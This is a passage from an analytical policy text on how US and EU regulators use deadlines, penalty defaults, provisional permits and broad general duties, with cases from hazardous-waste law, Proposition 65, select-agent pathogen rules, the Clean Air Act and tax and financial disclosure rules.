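The same programme also covered wastes that had no hammer. When EPA classified a new waste as hazardous after 1984, it had six months to decide on its land disposal, but missing the deadline did not restrict that disposal. The Environmental Defense Fund sued EPA in 1989, and EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Newly Listed Wastes and Hazardous Debris* (1992) followed under a proposed settlement that set a date of June 1992. The agency and the type of work were the same, so the hammer probably explains much of the difference, although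 some of the later wastes may have been harder to treat.

### What the deadlines cost

EPA had less time for work without deadlines. About 2,500 of the 5,000 sites that treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste may have been leaking, and the 1984 act gave EPA more power to order cleanups. But the act set no deadline for using that power, and by 1988 EPA had achieved very few cleanups. GAO's auditors reported that the cleanups could last until at least 2025. EPA estimated that about 800 of the sites might have to move to the Superfund programme, where taxpayers could pay for some of the cleanup.

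The director of EPA's waste office told the auditors that the deadlines had made the agency reactive. She had suspended work on some of them, including several decisions on whether to list specific chemicals, because she expected little benefit for the effort. Hammers were only part of this problem, since 68 of the 76 deadlines had no hammer. Her acting successor added that complexity and public involvement had also slowed work that had no deadline.

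The hammers also affected what kind of standards EPA wrote. Rosbe and Gulley had doubted that EPA could meet the deadlines without a simple new procedure for judging land disposal. EPA simplified the treatment standards by basing each one on what the best demonstrated available technology could achieve. It therefore did not have to work out a safe concentration for every chemical in every waste, much as its scoring system for spills had spared it full risk assessments. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the approach in 1989 but told EPA to explain it better. The drawback is that the best technology may clean a waste more or less than safety requires.

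The May 1990 rule fared worse in court. It mainly covered wastes that were hazardous because they were ignitable, corrosive, reactive or toxic, which made up more than half of the hazardous waste the country produced each year. EPA's November 1989 proposal had rejected dilution as a treatment for ignitable waste, but less than six months later the final rule let companies dilute many ignitable, corrosive and reactive wastes until the hazardous property disappeared.

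In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), the D.C. Circuit held that dilution could count as treatment only if it left no hazardous constituents that would endanger health or the environment. EPA conceded that dilution would fail this test for some wastes and had not shown that it would pass for others, so the court struck down the standard allowing dilution for both. It also sent back the standards for lead and chromium because EPA's data did not appear to support them. The court rejected industry's main argument, that EPA could not require treatment beyond the point at which a waste stopped being ignitable, corrosive, reactive or toxic.

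The short timetable may explain some of these mistakes, though OSHA faced no hammer and still lost its 1989 exposure limits for lack of evidence. Employers then went back to the lenient limits of 1971, whereas EPA's loss left the wastes concerned without a standard, so they faced the statutory ban. Industry groups persuaded the court to delay its order until January 1993, and EPA issued replacement standards for ignitable and corrosive wastes as an interim final rule that May.

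### Why a harsh default makes industry want the rule

The theory behind hammers comes from contract law. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term "purposefully set at what the parties would not want", which they called a penalty default. Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered a replacement part late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier did not know how much depended on the delivery. A miller who wants to be compensated for such losses must therefore tell the carrier about the risk, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

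Karkkainen's *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006) applied the idea to regulators. Companies usually know more than an agency about their own waste, and under ordinary rules they have good reason to keep quiet. A harsh default encourages them to share what they know. It can also lead them to do new studies, as some did under the one-pound spill limit, and it discourages them from obstructing the rulemaking. Karkkainen described the land-disposal ban as a penalty default with a time fuse.

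The effect on industry depends on the size of the penalty. If the finished fire-plan rule in the battery act would cost a typical warehouse $10,000 a year, for example, a one-year delay by the regulator would save the owner $10,000 before counting any penalty.

| What applies until the rule is ready | Yearly cost to the owner | Owner's gain from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10,000 |
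| A basic written plan | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| A ban on storing batteries | $100,000 | –$90,000 |

If the default is a basic written plan, the owner saves $8,000 for each year the rule is late. The owner may complain about uncertainty but has no reason to supply data or press the regulator to hurry. Under the ban, the owner would pay up to $90,000 to have the rule a year earlier. A soft hammer works like the written plan if meeting its conditions costs less than treating the waste, which would explain why EPA could let its deadlines for some of the 1988 and 1989 wastes pass.

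The threat is weaker if owners think the regulator will probably suspend the ban and leave no duty in place. If they put the probability of suspension at *q*, the expected yearly cost of a missed deadline is (1 – *q*) × $100,000. This is less than the $10,000 cost of the rule only if *q* is above 90%, so the threat can work even if owners expect a suspension.

On these figures, an owner facing the ban would accept any rule that cost less than $100,000 a year, but would prefer one that cost almost nothing. A regulator short of time could therefore satisfy the industry with a weak rule, and the 1990 dilution standard fits that pattern. The challenge to that standard came from environmental groups and a trade association of waste treatment companies, which had a commercial interest in strict standards.

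Hammers also punish companies for a regulator's failure, which seems unfair to those that have supplied all the information they were asked for. They make most sense where companies hold the missing information or have enough political influence to get an agency more staff. They make much less sense for small businesses, which may have neither, and Congress seems to have recognised this when it gave small waste producers a milder default.

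Some hammers give no one a reason to act faster. Under certain permit laws, an application is approved automatically if the agency does not decide in time. Karkkainen points out that an agency may be content with that result because it saves work.

### Proposition 65

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to give a "clear and reasonable warning" before exposing anyone to a chemical that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Violations can cost $2,500 a day each, and private citizens can sue.

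A business doesn't have to warn if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For carcinogens, this means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. The business must prove this even if the person suing offers no evidence of harm. In *Consumer Cause v. SmileCare* (2001), a California appeals court applied this rule to dentists whose fillings contained mercury.

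Few businesses can easily carry out such a risk assessment, so the law lets California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment publish a safe exposure level for each chemical. A business that stays below the level does not have to warn. The agency has no general duty to set levels and no deadline, so Proposition 65 is a penalty default but, unlike a hammer provision, has no fixed date.

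Much as the theory predicts, businesses helped the agency set levels by supplying data. By 2006 it had set nearly 300, according to Karkkainen, far faster than conventional regulation had managed. The total has since passed 300, but the state's list has grown to about 900 chemicals, so most still have no level.

David Roe, who helped write the law, credits it with an 85% fall in California's air emissions of carcinogens from 1988 to 1997, compared with a 50% fall nationally. That comparison probably overstates the law's effect, because other regulations and a national register of toxic emissions also gave companies reasons to cut pollution.

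Critics commonly say that Proposition 65 produces too many warnings. Signs appear in car parks, hotels and restaurants, so people learn to ignore them. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge found that Starbucks and other coffee sellers had not proved that acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted, posed no significant risk in their coffee. The state had to exempt coffee by regulation the next year. Legislators in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas considered similar laws but did not pass them.

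The payoff example helps explain the excess warnings. A business can be sued for failing to warn but traditionally risked little by warning unnecessarily. The default is mild for a car park owner because a sign costs almost nothing, and posting one is easier than measuring exhaust fumes or helping the state set a level. The default was harsher for manufacturers, who worried that a label would put off customers, and some removed lead from taps, crystal glass and the foil on wine bottles.

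### Mortgages and the power to make exceptions

Congress used hammers again after the financial crisis, in Title XIV of the Dodd-Frank Act. The title requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay the loan, and the CFPB had until 21 January 2013 to write the detailed rules. Any provision without a final rule on that date would take effect as Congress had written it. Lenders would then have had to apply the statute's broad standard without detailed rules, and a borrower facing foreclosure could use a violation to reduce the debt.

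The CFPB issued the central rule on 10 January 2013 and finished the main package ten days later. It took until 2023 to issue its first rule under section 1071, which covers small-business lending data and had no hammer. Mortgages were more urgent, since bad ones had helped to cause the crisis, and the Federal Reserve had already proposed a version of the central rule in 2011. Still, the CFPB's punctuality was unusual, as regulators were then missing more than half of their Dodd-Frank deadlines.

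The CFPB also exempted lenders from some of the new disclosure requirements in November 2012, two months before they would have taken effect. It wanted to combine those disclosures with a redesign of mortgage forms, which would take longer. The combined forms did not come into use until October 2015. The exemption was reasonable, because lenders would otherwise have had to change their forms twice, but it meant that the deadline bound the CFPB only where the agency chose not to make an exception.

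### The postponed hammer in the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 told EPA to set limits on toxic air pollution for each category of industrial plant, with the last limits due on 15 November 2000. Under section 112(j), if EPA was late for a category, every major plant in it had to apply for a permit within 18 months of the missed deadline. State officials would then set a limit for each plant, equal to what they thought EPA's standard would have been.

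EPA missed the November 2000 deadline for dozens of categories, so the applications were due on 15 May 2002. In April 2002 EPA split the application into two parts. The penalty technically took effect in May, but at first plants had to submit only a short form identifying themselves. They had two more years to provide the detailed information that officials needed to set limits.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. In May 2003, after a settlement, EPA replaced the two-year extension with a series of earlier dates tied to its timetable for the remaining standards. It had issued most of those standards by early 2004. The D.C. Circuit struck down the ones for brick kilns and industrial boilers in 2007, so here too a late rush may have produced weak rules.

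Section 112(j) was a weaker threat than the land-disposal bans even before EPA postponed it. It did not stop any plant from operating, and the limit in each permit was supposed to match the one EPA would eventually set. The main added burdens were paperwork and the risk that a state would guess a stricter limit than EPA's. State agencies also had reason to welcome the postponement, because they would have had to do much of the work.

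Congress set the 18-month deadline by statute but let EPA decide what a complete application contained. EPA could therefore remove most of what the deadline required without changing the date. The land-disposal provisions gave EPA less room to do this, because they specified the consequence of a missed deadline and capped the length of any variance.

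## Provisional permission for existing activities: hazardous waste and dangerous pathogens

Provisional permission is a temporary right to continue an existing activity, on minimum conditions, until the regulator decides on a full permit. More than 1,500 hazardous waste disposal sites relied on such an arrangement, under which the law treated them as if they had permits while EPA decided their applications. The 1984 act that threatened to ban the land disposal of hazardous waste also set an end date for this arrangement.

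Legislators need something like provisional permission whenever they start to require permits for work already under way. If the battery act required a permit from day 180, every warehouse would have to close that day, because no regulator could judge thousands of applications at once. Delaying the duty until the regulator had judged them all could let the worst warehouses carry on unchanged for years. Under provisional permission, each owner sends the regulator a short notice of what the warehouse stores, follows a few basic rules, and can keep the warehouse open until the regulator decides. The regulator soon has a list of warehouses and can inspect the most dangerous first.

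### Interim status for waste sites

Section 3005 of RCRA prohibits anyone from treating, storing or disposing of hazardous waste without a permit. Subsection (e), in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, let existing sites keep operating temporarily under what is called interim status. A site qualified if it existed on 19 November 1980, had notified EPA of its activities and had applied for a permit. The law then treated the site as having a permit until EPA made a final decision on the application. An owner could lose this protection if the decision was late because the owner had failed to supply information that EPA reasonably needed.

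EPA split the permit application into two parts. The short Part A was enough for interim status, and EPA could ask later for Part B, which contained the detailed engineering information.

Owners also had to follow interim standards. For land disposal sites, the most important concerned groundwater. An owner generally needed at least one monitoring well upstream of the site and three downstream, so that a difference between the samples would reveal a leak. They also had to show that they had money to close the site properly and insurance to compensate anyone it injured.

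Interim status had no general end date, and EPA was slow to decide permit applications. *RCRA's Statutory and Regulatory Framework* (McMichael, 2010) lists delay in issuing permits among the complaints that led Congress to rewrite the law in 1984. Congress gave EPA until November 1988 to decide the pending applications from land disposal sites, until 1989 for incinerators and until 1992 for everything else. A storage site that was open in 1980 could therefore operate legally for 12 years without a decision. The Environmental Law Reporter (1996) describes a case from the 1990s in which a court held a company to the interim standards because its site had existed in November 1980.

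Owners had little reason to press for a permit decision while the interim standards were easier to meet than those for a permit. Congress also narrowed that gap by requiring landfills that took waste after 26 July 1982 to meet the groundwater standards for new, permitted sites. It gave most surface impoundments until November 1988 to meet the design standards for new ones or stop taking waste.

### The November 1985 cut-off

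Congress set a much earlier deadline for land disposal sites. Under the 1984 act, a site would lose interim status on 8 November 1985 unless its owner applied for a final permit and certified that the site met the groundwater and financial requirements that already applied to it.

Most sites could not certify or chose not to. GAO reported in January 1987 that 543 of the country's 1,538 land disposal sites had certified and 995 (65%) had lost their interim status. Those that lost it had to stop taking hazardous waste at once. The figure somewhat overstates the effect because some sites had already closed before the cut-off, including 67 of the 458 that did not certify in the three EPA regions GAO examined. At least four owners wanted to certify but could not buy liability insurance, which was scarce at the time.

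Nearly all the sites seem to have obeyed. EPA inspected 96% of them within about a year and concluded that 62 had operated illegally after the cut-off and that 23 had certified falsely or wrongly. EPA could prove illegal operation more easily than inadequate monitoring, because an inspector could usually see whether a site was still taking waste, while experts often disagreed about where the groundwater flowed.

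EPA accepted some certificates that it had reason to doubt. Auditors reviewed 52 accepted certificates and found compliance problems at 16 or more of the sites. Headquarters had told regional offices to seek closure only when they and the state agreed on a "strong, consistent case". Officials also admitted that weak enforcement before 1985 had hurt them, since a regulator that has approved a site's wells for years will struggle to convince a judge that they were never good enough. In one case, a state ordered an owner to install a system that EPA thought had too few wells. The owner installed it and certified compliance, and EPA then ordered the site to close.

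Courts were stricter than EPA's regional offices. A federal court in Ohio held that interim status ended automatically for a site whose owner had certified only that it had applied for insurance, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Clow Water Sys* (1988). In *US EPA v. Environmental Waste Control, Inc* (1989), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana found a landfill's certificate false. It rejected the owner's plea of good faith, although his insurance agent had relied on wrong advice from EPA's telephone hotline. The rulings made the cut-off hard to evade but were harsh on owners who had tried to find out what the law required.

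Dealing with the hazardous waste already at 995 sites was harder. An owner who stops taking waste still has to remove what is there, or cap it and monitor the groundwater for 30 years. EPA required owners to submit closure plans by 23 November 1985 and finish the work a year later. By September 1986, EPA or the states had approved 191 plans nationally. In the three regions, two sites had completed closure.

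EPA expected the work to continue into 1990. Officials mainly blamed a staff shortage, and the staff they had were busy with permits for the surviving sites because those permits had a statutory deadline. Meanwhile, the closing sites still had to follow the interim standards, including those many of them had just failed to certify compliance with.

### The ban on restricted persons

U.S. controls on dangerous pathogens followed a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail for a laboratory that was actually his house. No law prohibited him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Stephen Morse, an official at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who helped design the new rules, describes the case in *Pathogen Security* (2015). From April 1997, laboratories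 that shipped or received any of 42 listed "select agents" had to register with CDC.

A laboratory that kept a listed pathogen without transferring it did not have to register. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. When the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held anthrax, CDC could name only those that had transferred it since 1997.

Congress responded in two stages. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed on 26 October 2001, made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent. The category covered people with serious criminal charges or convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, people who had been committed to a mental institution, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. It also covered nationals of countries the State Department listed as sponsors of terrorism, except permanent residents.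 The Act separately made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for anyone to knowingly hold a biological agent without a peaceful justification.

The ban could bind at once because regulators had nothing left to decide. The list of agents already existed, and each category depended on a fact about the person that a court could establish. But laboratories did not get an official system for checking their staff until the next act. The first prosecutions alarmed scientists, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, which describes a defendant who avoided prison but was left with a record that could end his hopes of a military career.

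### Declaring what the freezer holds

The second stage was the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, signed on 12 June 2002. At first, it required holders only to declare what they had. Everyone who possessed a select agent had to notify the health department by 10 September, 90 days after signing, and holders of dangerous livestock pathogens had another month to notify the Department of Agriculture.

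CDC took seven of those 13 weeks to prepare even a simple form, because it first had to consult the public and get approval from the White House budget office. CDC's *Notice of OMB Approval of Data Collection* (2002), published on 6 August, estimated that the form would take two hours on average to complete. The agency planned to post it to about 190,000 facilities. It used the 1996 list of agents and left changes for later, so the duty did not have to wait for a new definition.

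CDC made the declaration more useful in two ways. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories had expected an exemption, but CDC told them to declare first and promised to write the exemption afterwards. It also asked facilities without select agents to say so. It admitted that the act did not explicitly address this, but argued that it needed to know the "potential universe of possessors". Without those replies, CDC could not have distinguished a laboratory with nothing to declare from one that had ignored the letter.

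Far fewer facilities needed continuing supervision than were on the mailing list. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and over 13,000 people had approval to work with select agents, according to Morse.

### Provisional certificates

CDC issued the full requirements in an interim final rule on 13 December 2002. Because Congress had ordered that form of rule and set its start date, CDC did not have to rely on the tight timetable as good cause for skipping prior public comment. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) required registration, security and emergency plans, training, records, and an FBI "security risk assessment" of each person with access. The rule took effect on 7 February 2003.

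CDC had still asked for comments on the list of agents that August, and the 22 replies improved it. The draft covered the "full-length" genetic material of certain viruses. Commenters pointed out that someone could avoid the rule by removing a single unit from a genome, leaving it just as dangerous. CDC changed the text to cover any form that could produce infectious virus. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the programme still covers only whole genomes and not shorter pieces, a gap that matters more now that laboratories can order synthetic DNA.

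Laboratories that already held select agents lawfully could continue working while the requirements phased in, provided the FBI had cleared them and their staff by 12 November 2003. New laboratories had to meet every requirement before starting. Congress had made the same distinction between existing and new operators for waste sites.

The FBI could not finish its assessments by the deadline. By the autumn it had moved staff from other programmes to help and had completed over 5,000 assessments, some in two weeks and others in several months. But it had also sent more than 2,450 letters about incomplete applications, and it calculated that it could not process those applications in time even if the missing papers arrived immediately.

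On 3 November, nine days before the deadline, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2003) created provisional registration certificates for laboratories and provisional access for individuals. Anyone who met the other requirements and whose complete information reached the government before 12 November could continue until the health secretary made a decision. CDC said the change would prevent disruption for hundreds of organisations and thousands of people. The Department of Agriculture made the same change to its own rule, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005).

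People who had not sent their fingerprints by the deadline had to stop work, while those who had could continue despite the FBI's backlog. This meant that someone the FBI had not yet cleared might be handling anthrax. The 2001 ban covered part of that risk, because a restricted person with provisional access would still be committing a crime.

The provisional certificates had no expiry date. CDC published its final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, in the Federal Register on 18 March 2005, about 16 months after the certificates began.

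### What happened to the research

Many scientists feared that the laws would drive people out of the field. Dias, Casman and colleagues tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010 by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 with those on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. If the laws had hurt research, work on anthrax and Ebola should have fared worse than work on *Klebsiella*.

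By several measures, they did better. The number of papers a year rose markedly, as did funding, and new scientists entered the field. Research spread across more institutions, even though security costs might have concentrated it in the few that could afford them. However, authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen with the control organism. Morse suggests that some may have been graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees.

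The striking result was the cost per paper, which follows from the study's counts of papers per million dollars of research funding. The table uses those counts as Morse reports them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
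| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control organism also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. If anthrax and Ebola costs would otherwise have risen in the same proportion as the control's, the laws multiplied costs by about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* relies on the anthrax figures, but the study's design does not justify so firm a headline. The anthrax letters, the laws and a surge of biodefence money all came within about a year, and none of them affected the control organism. The new money probably went first into buildings, equipment and training, which produce papers only later. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research involved, including the rising price of laboratory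 animals and of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. He is a CDC official who worked on the original rules, so he has some interest in the answer, but his objection is sound. The study also cannot separate the effects of the 2001 ban from those of the registration system, or measure how the laws affected security.

The findings on collaboration are equally hard to attribute to the laws. Joint papers between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for anthrax, and the fall was only in work that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, the work the laws affected least. The scientists interviewed mostly thought that collaboration had grown since 2002, though it had become slower and required much more paperwork. In a separate survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research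 funds.

The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators had destroyed collections of microbes when the rules arrived, to avoid registering them. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select-agent work. Morse replies that CDC's programme tried hard to find new holders for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many collections had already disappeared for lack of money. The evidence of this destruction is anecdotal and will probably remain so, because a curator who destroyed samples before declaring them left no official record. Some destruction was deliberate policy, since diagnostic laboratories could avoid registering only if they destroyed or transferred any select agent within seven days of identifying it in a patient's sample.

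The system's effect on security is harder to assess than its cost. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of select agents and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, but there is no comparable record from before 2002. Most researchers seem to have eventually accepted the system, since 93% of those in a later survey agreed that the agents should be regulated.

### When provisional permission works

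Provisional permission worked best where the regulator could count the people it covered. EPA could list 1,538 land disposal sites and inspect nearly all of them in a year. The select-agent laws covered a few hundred laboratories, though CDC had to write to 190,000 facilities to find them. EPA could only guess how many businesses had obeyed the 1986 duty to notify states about dangerous chemicals. A battery act could use provisional permission for commercial warehouses, but it would be unworkable for garages that hold electric bicycles.

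The first filing needs to be simple enough for most people to get right. In the 2002 declaration, laboratories reported what they held and where. The security assessment required a form and usable fingerprints from every person, and the FBI sent roughly one letter about an incomplete file for every two assessments it finished. The basic conditions should also be easy to check. It is much easier to check whether a site has insurance than whether its wells are in the right place, although private insurers did not always sell the required coverage.

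An end date matters most where staying provisional is cheaper than getting a permit. Hazardous waste sites spent years in interim status before Congress set a date by which owners had to show compliance. For incinerators and other sites, interim status ended on a set date only if the owner had failed to apply in time, so owners who applied on time did not lose their sites because EPA was slow. This is fairer to owners than a hammer provision, which takes effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline, but it puts less pressure on the regulator. Drafters who want both fairness and pressure could set one date for the owner's application and another, enforceable in court, for the regulator's decision.

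Drafters also have to plan for operators who lose provisional permission. A warehouse owner who loses it still has a warehouse full of batteries and may have no income to pay for moving them. The battery act could require each owner to set aside money for removal when making the first filing, and could give the regulator enough staff to supervise closures. EPA had a set-aside requirement but had not enforced it consistently before November 1985, and it had too few staff to supervise closures.

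## Broad duties applied before the detail exists

Provisional permission still needs a regulator that can write a few basic conditions in time. A legislature does not need even those if it requires people to achieve a result, such as preventing accidents, or follow a principle, such as describing an investment honestly. For example, the legislature could drop the fire plan from the battery act and require owners to prevent fires and limit the damage from any that start. Owners could begin complying at once, without waiting for a rule. But someone still has to decide what counts as compliance, and if the regulator has not, the people under the duty may decide for themselves.

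### The general duty to prevent chemical accidents

In 1984 a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. A similar release in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 to hospital. Congress responded with the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which required EPA to list dangerous substances and write accident-prevention rules for plants that held them. Section 112(r)(1) of the Act, known as the general duty clause, also imposed a duty that depends on neither the list nor the rules.

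The clause covers anyone who owns or operates a site that produces, processes, handles or stores "extremely hazardous substances". EPA's *Guidance for Implementation of the General Duty Clause* (2000), written for the agency's inspectors, divides the duty into three obligations. Owners and operators must use appropriate methods to identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences of any release that does happen.

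The general duty has applied since 15 November 1990. EPA issued its detailed risk-management rule in 1996 but could enforce it only from 21 June 1999, so the duty applied without an enforceable detailed rule for more than eight and a half years. Inspectors now check a plant against the rule first and use the general duty for whatever the rule does not cover.

Congress did not define "extremely hazardous". EPA relies on a Senate committee report, which described them as substances whose short-term release could cause death, injury or property damage because they are toxic, reactive, flammable, volatile or corrosive. The detailed rule applies only to listed substances above set quantities, but EPA (2013) says in a fact sheet that the clause applies to "any amount". An owner who cuts stocks to avoid the rule is therefore still bound by the clause.

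The same fact sheet describes a plant that installed water sprinklers over chemicals that react dangerously with water. The plant would have complied with a rule that merely required sprinklers, but it did not meet the general duty, which required a system that suited the chemicals.

### Proving a breach without a rule

Congress modelled the clause on a similar duty in the 1970 workplace-safety act, and EPA took the test for a breach from a 1983 workplace case, *Duriron*. The test has four elements, and all four were disputed after a tank of the solvent toluene exploded at American Acryl's plant in Harris County, Texas, in December 2009. The explosion destroyed the tank and sent two employees to hospital for observation. EPA proposed a $37,500 penalty. The table lists the arguments reported in *Order on Respondent's Motion to Dismiss*, a 2011 ruling by an EPA administrative judge.

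| What EPA must show | EPA's argument | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plant had a hazard | The explosion showed failures in managing the process | The explosion happened inside the tank, before any release |
| The owner or its industry recognised the hazard | The company had installed an oxygen alarm, and chemical engineers had published guidelines for finding such hazards | It had not foreseen that so much oxygen could reach the tank |
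| A release was likely to cause harm | Safety data sheets describe toluene as toxic, volatile and corrosive | Toluene is on neither federal list, and the toluene that escaped hurt nobody |
| The owner could have removed or reduced the hazard | The company switched off the alarm sensor after 150 warnings and kept running the tank | It responded to the alarm, but the response did not work |

The judge refused to dismiss the case. EPA did not have to prove that a release had happened or hurt anyone, because the duty exists to prevent releases. The company's ignorance of the hazard was not in itself a defence, since that would reward owners for not looking for hazards. The test was whether the company's hazard assessment matched industry custom and practice.

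Published codes and customary practice thus supply much of the detail that a regulation would otherwise provide, but they are only a minimum. Under EPA's guidance for inspectors, an owner may have to do more than the industry standard if that standard is inadequate, and an owner with no applicable standard still has to find and control the hazards.

The judge did not give EPA everything it asked for. She declined to find immediately that toluene was extremely hazardous, because that depended partly on how much the plant had stored, which nobody had yet established. Her reasoning is in some tension with the phrase "any amount" in EPA's fact sheet. EPA also cited an earlier case to show that even water could qualify as extremely hazardous, but she gave the case almost no weight because the parties had settled it.

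The sums in ordinary cases are modest. In 2011 EPA's office for Texas and four neighbouring states issued 23 orders under the clause. The orders required $108,743 of corrective work in total, an average of less than $5,000 per order. In New England, EPA fined two manufacturing and distribution facilities $179,000.

Only EPA can bring these cases, because Congress barred citizen suits under the clause and EPA has not delegated its enforcement to any state. In its *Order Denying a Petition for Objection to Permit* (2021), EPA rejected environmental groups' request that a Georgia wood-pellet mill's air permit include specific measures against dust explosions. Citizens can sue to enforce permit terms, so including them would have let citizens enforce the duty indirectly. EPA added that an owner's obligations are "necessarily fluid", because an owner who learns of a new hazard and a feasible remedy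 has to act even if the permit does not mention it.

The clause probably had limited effect in its early years, because even a duty that needs no regulation has to be publicized. EPA's guidance for inspectors came out almost a decade after the duty began, and by 2012 the agency had acknowledged that several companies had not known the clause could apply to plants outside the detailed rule.

### The objection to an open-ended duty

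Industry groups object that they cannot know when they have done enough. In *Support the General Duty Clarification Act* (2012), 17 trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, told members of Congress that EPA was imposing substantial penalties without ever proposing a rule on compliance. The bill they supported would have required EPA to finish such a rule before finding anyone in violation. A duty that binds by its own words would then have depended on the regulator acting first.

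By contrast, environmental campaigners and others, including the former EPA head Christine Todd Whitman, wanted the agency to use the clause to make high-risk plants adopt inherently safer technology. A later version of the bill was a response to them, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 888 and General Duty Clause* (2013). Their demand had some basis, since EPA had already told owners in its guidance to substitute less hazardous chemicals where possible. In 2012, EPA's advisory council on environmental justice made a related request for new rules. The reply, posted by EPA (2015), cited a new executive order on chemical safety but did not commit the agency to using the clause.

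Congress did not pass the bill. During the first Trump administration, a coalition of trade associations was still seeking a meeting about the clause's scope, according to an email from the Agricultural Retailers Association.

The usual reply to the vagueness objection is that fair notice requires less precision in laws that regulate businesses, because businesses can be expected to check the rules of their trade. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit found the workplace duty clear enough because it covered only preventable hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. EPA made a similar argument against American Acryl, pointing to industry codes and the agency's own guidance. The judge left the vagueness question open until the facts were known.

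The reply is convincing on precautions, because a chemical company can look up how its industry stores a solvent. It is less convincing on which substances the duty covers. The Senate's draft of the 1990 act named toluene as an extremely hazardous substance and the final act did not, so a company could reasonably have thought Congress had decided to leave it out. EPA warned in 1994 that its list was not complete, but it never said how far the duty extended beyond the list.

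The finished rule has since affected how EPA applies the older duty. *Enforcement Trends Under The Clean Air Act's General Duty Clause* (2020), a note by the law firm Williams Mullen, reported that EPA seemed to expect plants with unlisted chemicals to have a risk-management plan if a release could be catastrophic. The rule had become evidence of what a careful owner does, even at plants it does not cover.

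### Good-faith compliance

Under a good-faith compliance standard, regulated parties may follow a reasonable reading of the statute until the regulations are issued. This answers the objection that they lack notice of what the law requires, and the duty stays in force. Its value depends on who decides what was reasonable and when the standard ends.

Section 409A of the US tax code, enacted in October 2004, restricts when employees can receive pay they have earned but agreed to take later. If a plan breaks the restrictions, the employee immediately owes income tax on the deferred pay, plus an additional 20% tax and interest. The section applied to pay deferred from 1 January 2005, about ten weeks after enactment. The IRS therefore announced that it would accept a reasonable, good-faith interpretation of the section during 2005.

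Employers interpreted the law first, because they wrote and ran the plans. IRS auditors could then disagree, and a court could disagree with the auditors. Following the proposed regulations counted as good faith, but so could following another reasonable reading. This flexibility helped employers, although employees, who had usually not chosen the reading, would owe any extra tax.

The IRS extended the standard three times, so it lasted four years instead of one. The Treasury issued the main regulations in April 2007, and the standard ended on 31 December 2008 because each extension had an end date. Employers also had to bring the text of their plans into line by then. In December 2008 the Treasury proposed rules for calculating the income to be taxed after a violation, and 15 years later it still had not made them final.

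Regulators set no such date under the No Surprises Act, which protects American patients from unexpected bills by doctors outside their insurer's network. Most of its duties began in January 2022. In August 2021 the three federal departments responsible said they would not have rules ready for several of these duties, including the duty to keep accurate directories of doctors. They told insurers to follow a good-faith, reasonable interpretation of the law until the rules came. More than three years later the departments had still not written the rules on directories.

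For directories, however, the departments made good faith easy to check. If a patient relied on a wrong entry, the departments would treat the insurer as complying as long as it charged the patient no more than the in-network price. This protected the patient regardless of how the insurer had interpreted the statute. It is a better design than requiring only good faith, which mostly protects the party under the duty.

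### How funds turned a disclosure duty into a label

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) shows what can happen when many firms apply their own reasonable readings at once. Since 10 March 2021, it has required fund managers and other financial firms to tell customers how they take environmental and social matters into account. The technical standards, which contain the detailed templates, were late, but the European Commission had told firms in October 2020 to follow the general principles from the start date anyway. The standards applied from 1 January 2023, so firms worked without them for nearly 22 months.

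Two of its articles matter most for funds. Article 8 covers a product that promotes environmental or social characteristics, provided that the companies it invests in are well governed. Article 9 covers a product that has sustainable investment as its objective. An investment is "sustainable" if it passes three tests:

- it goes into an economic activity that contributes to an environmental or social objective;
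- it does not significantly harm any other such objective;
- the company follows good governance practices.

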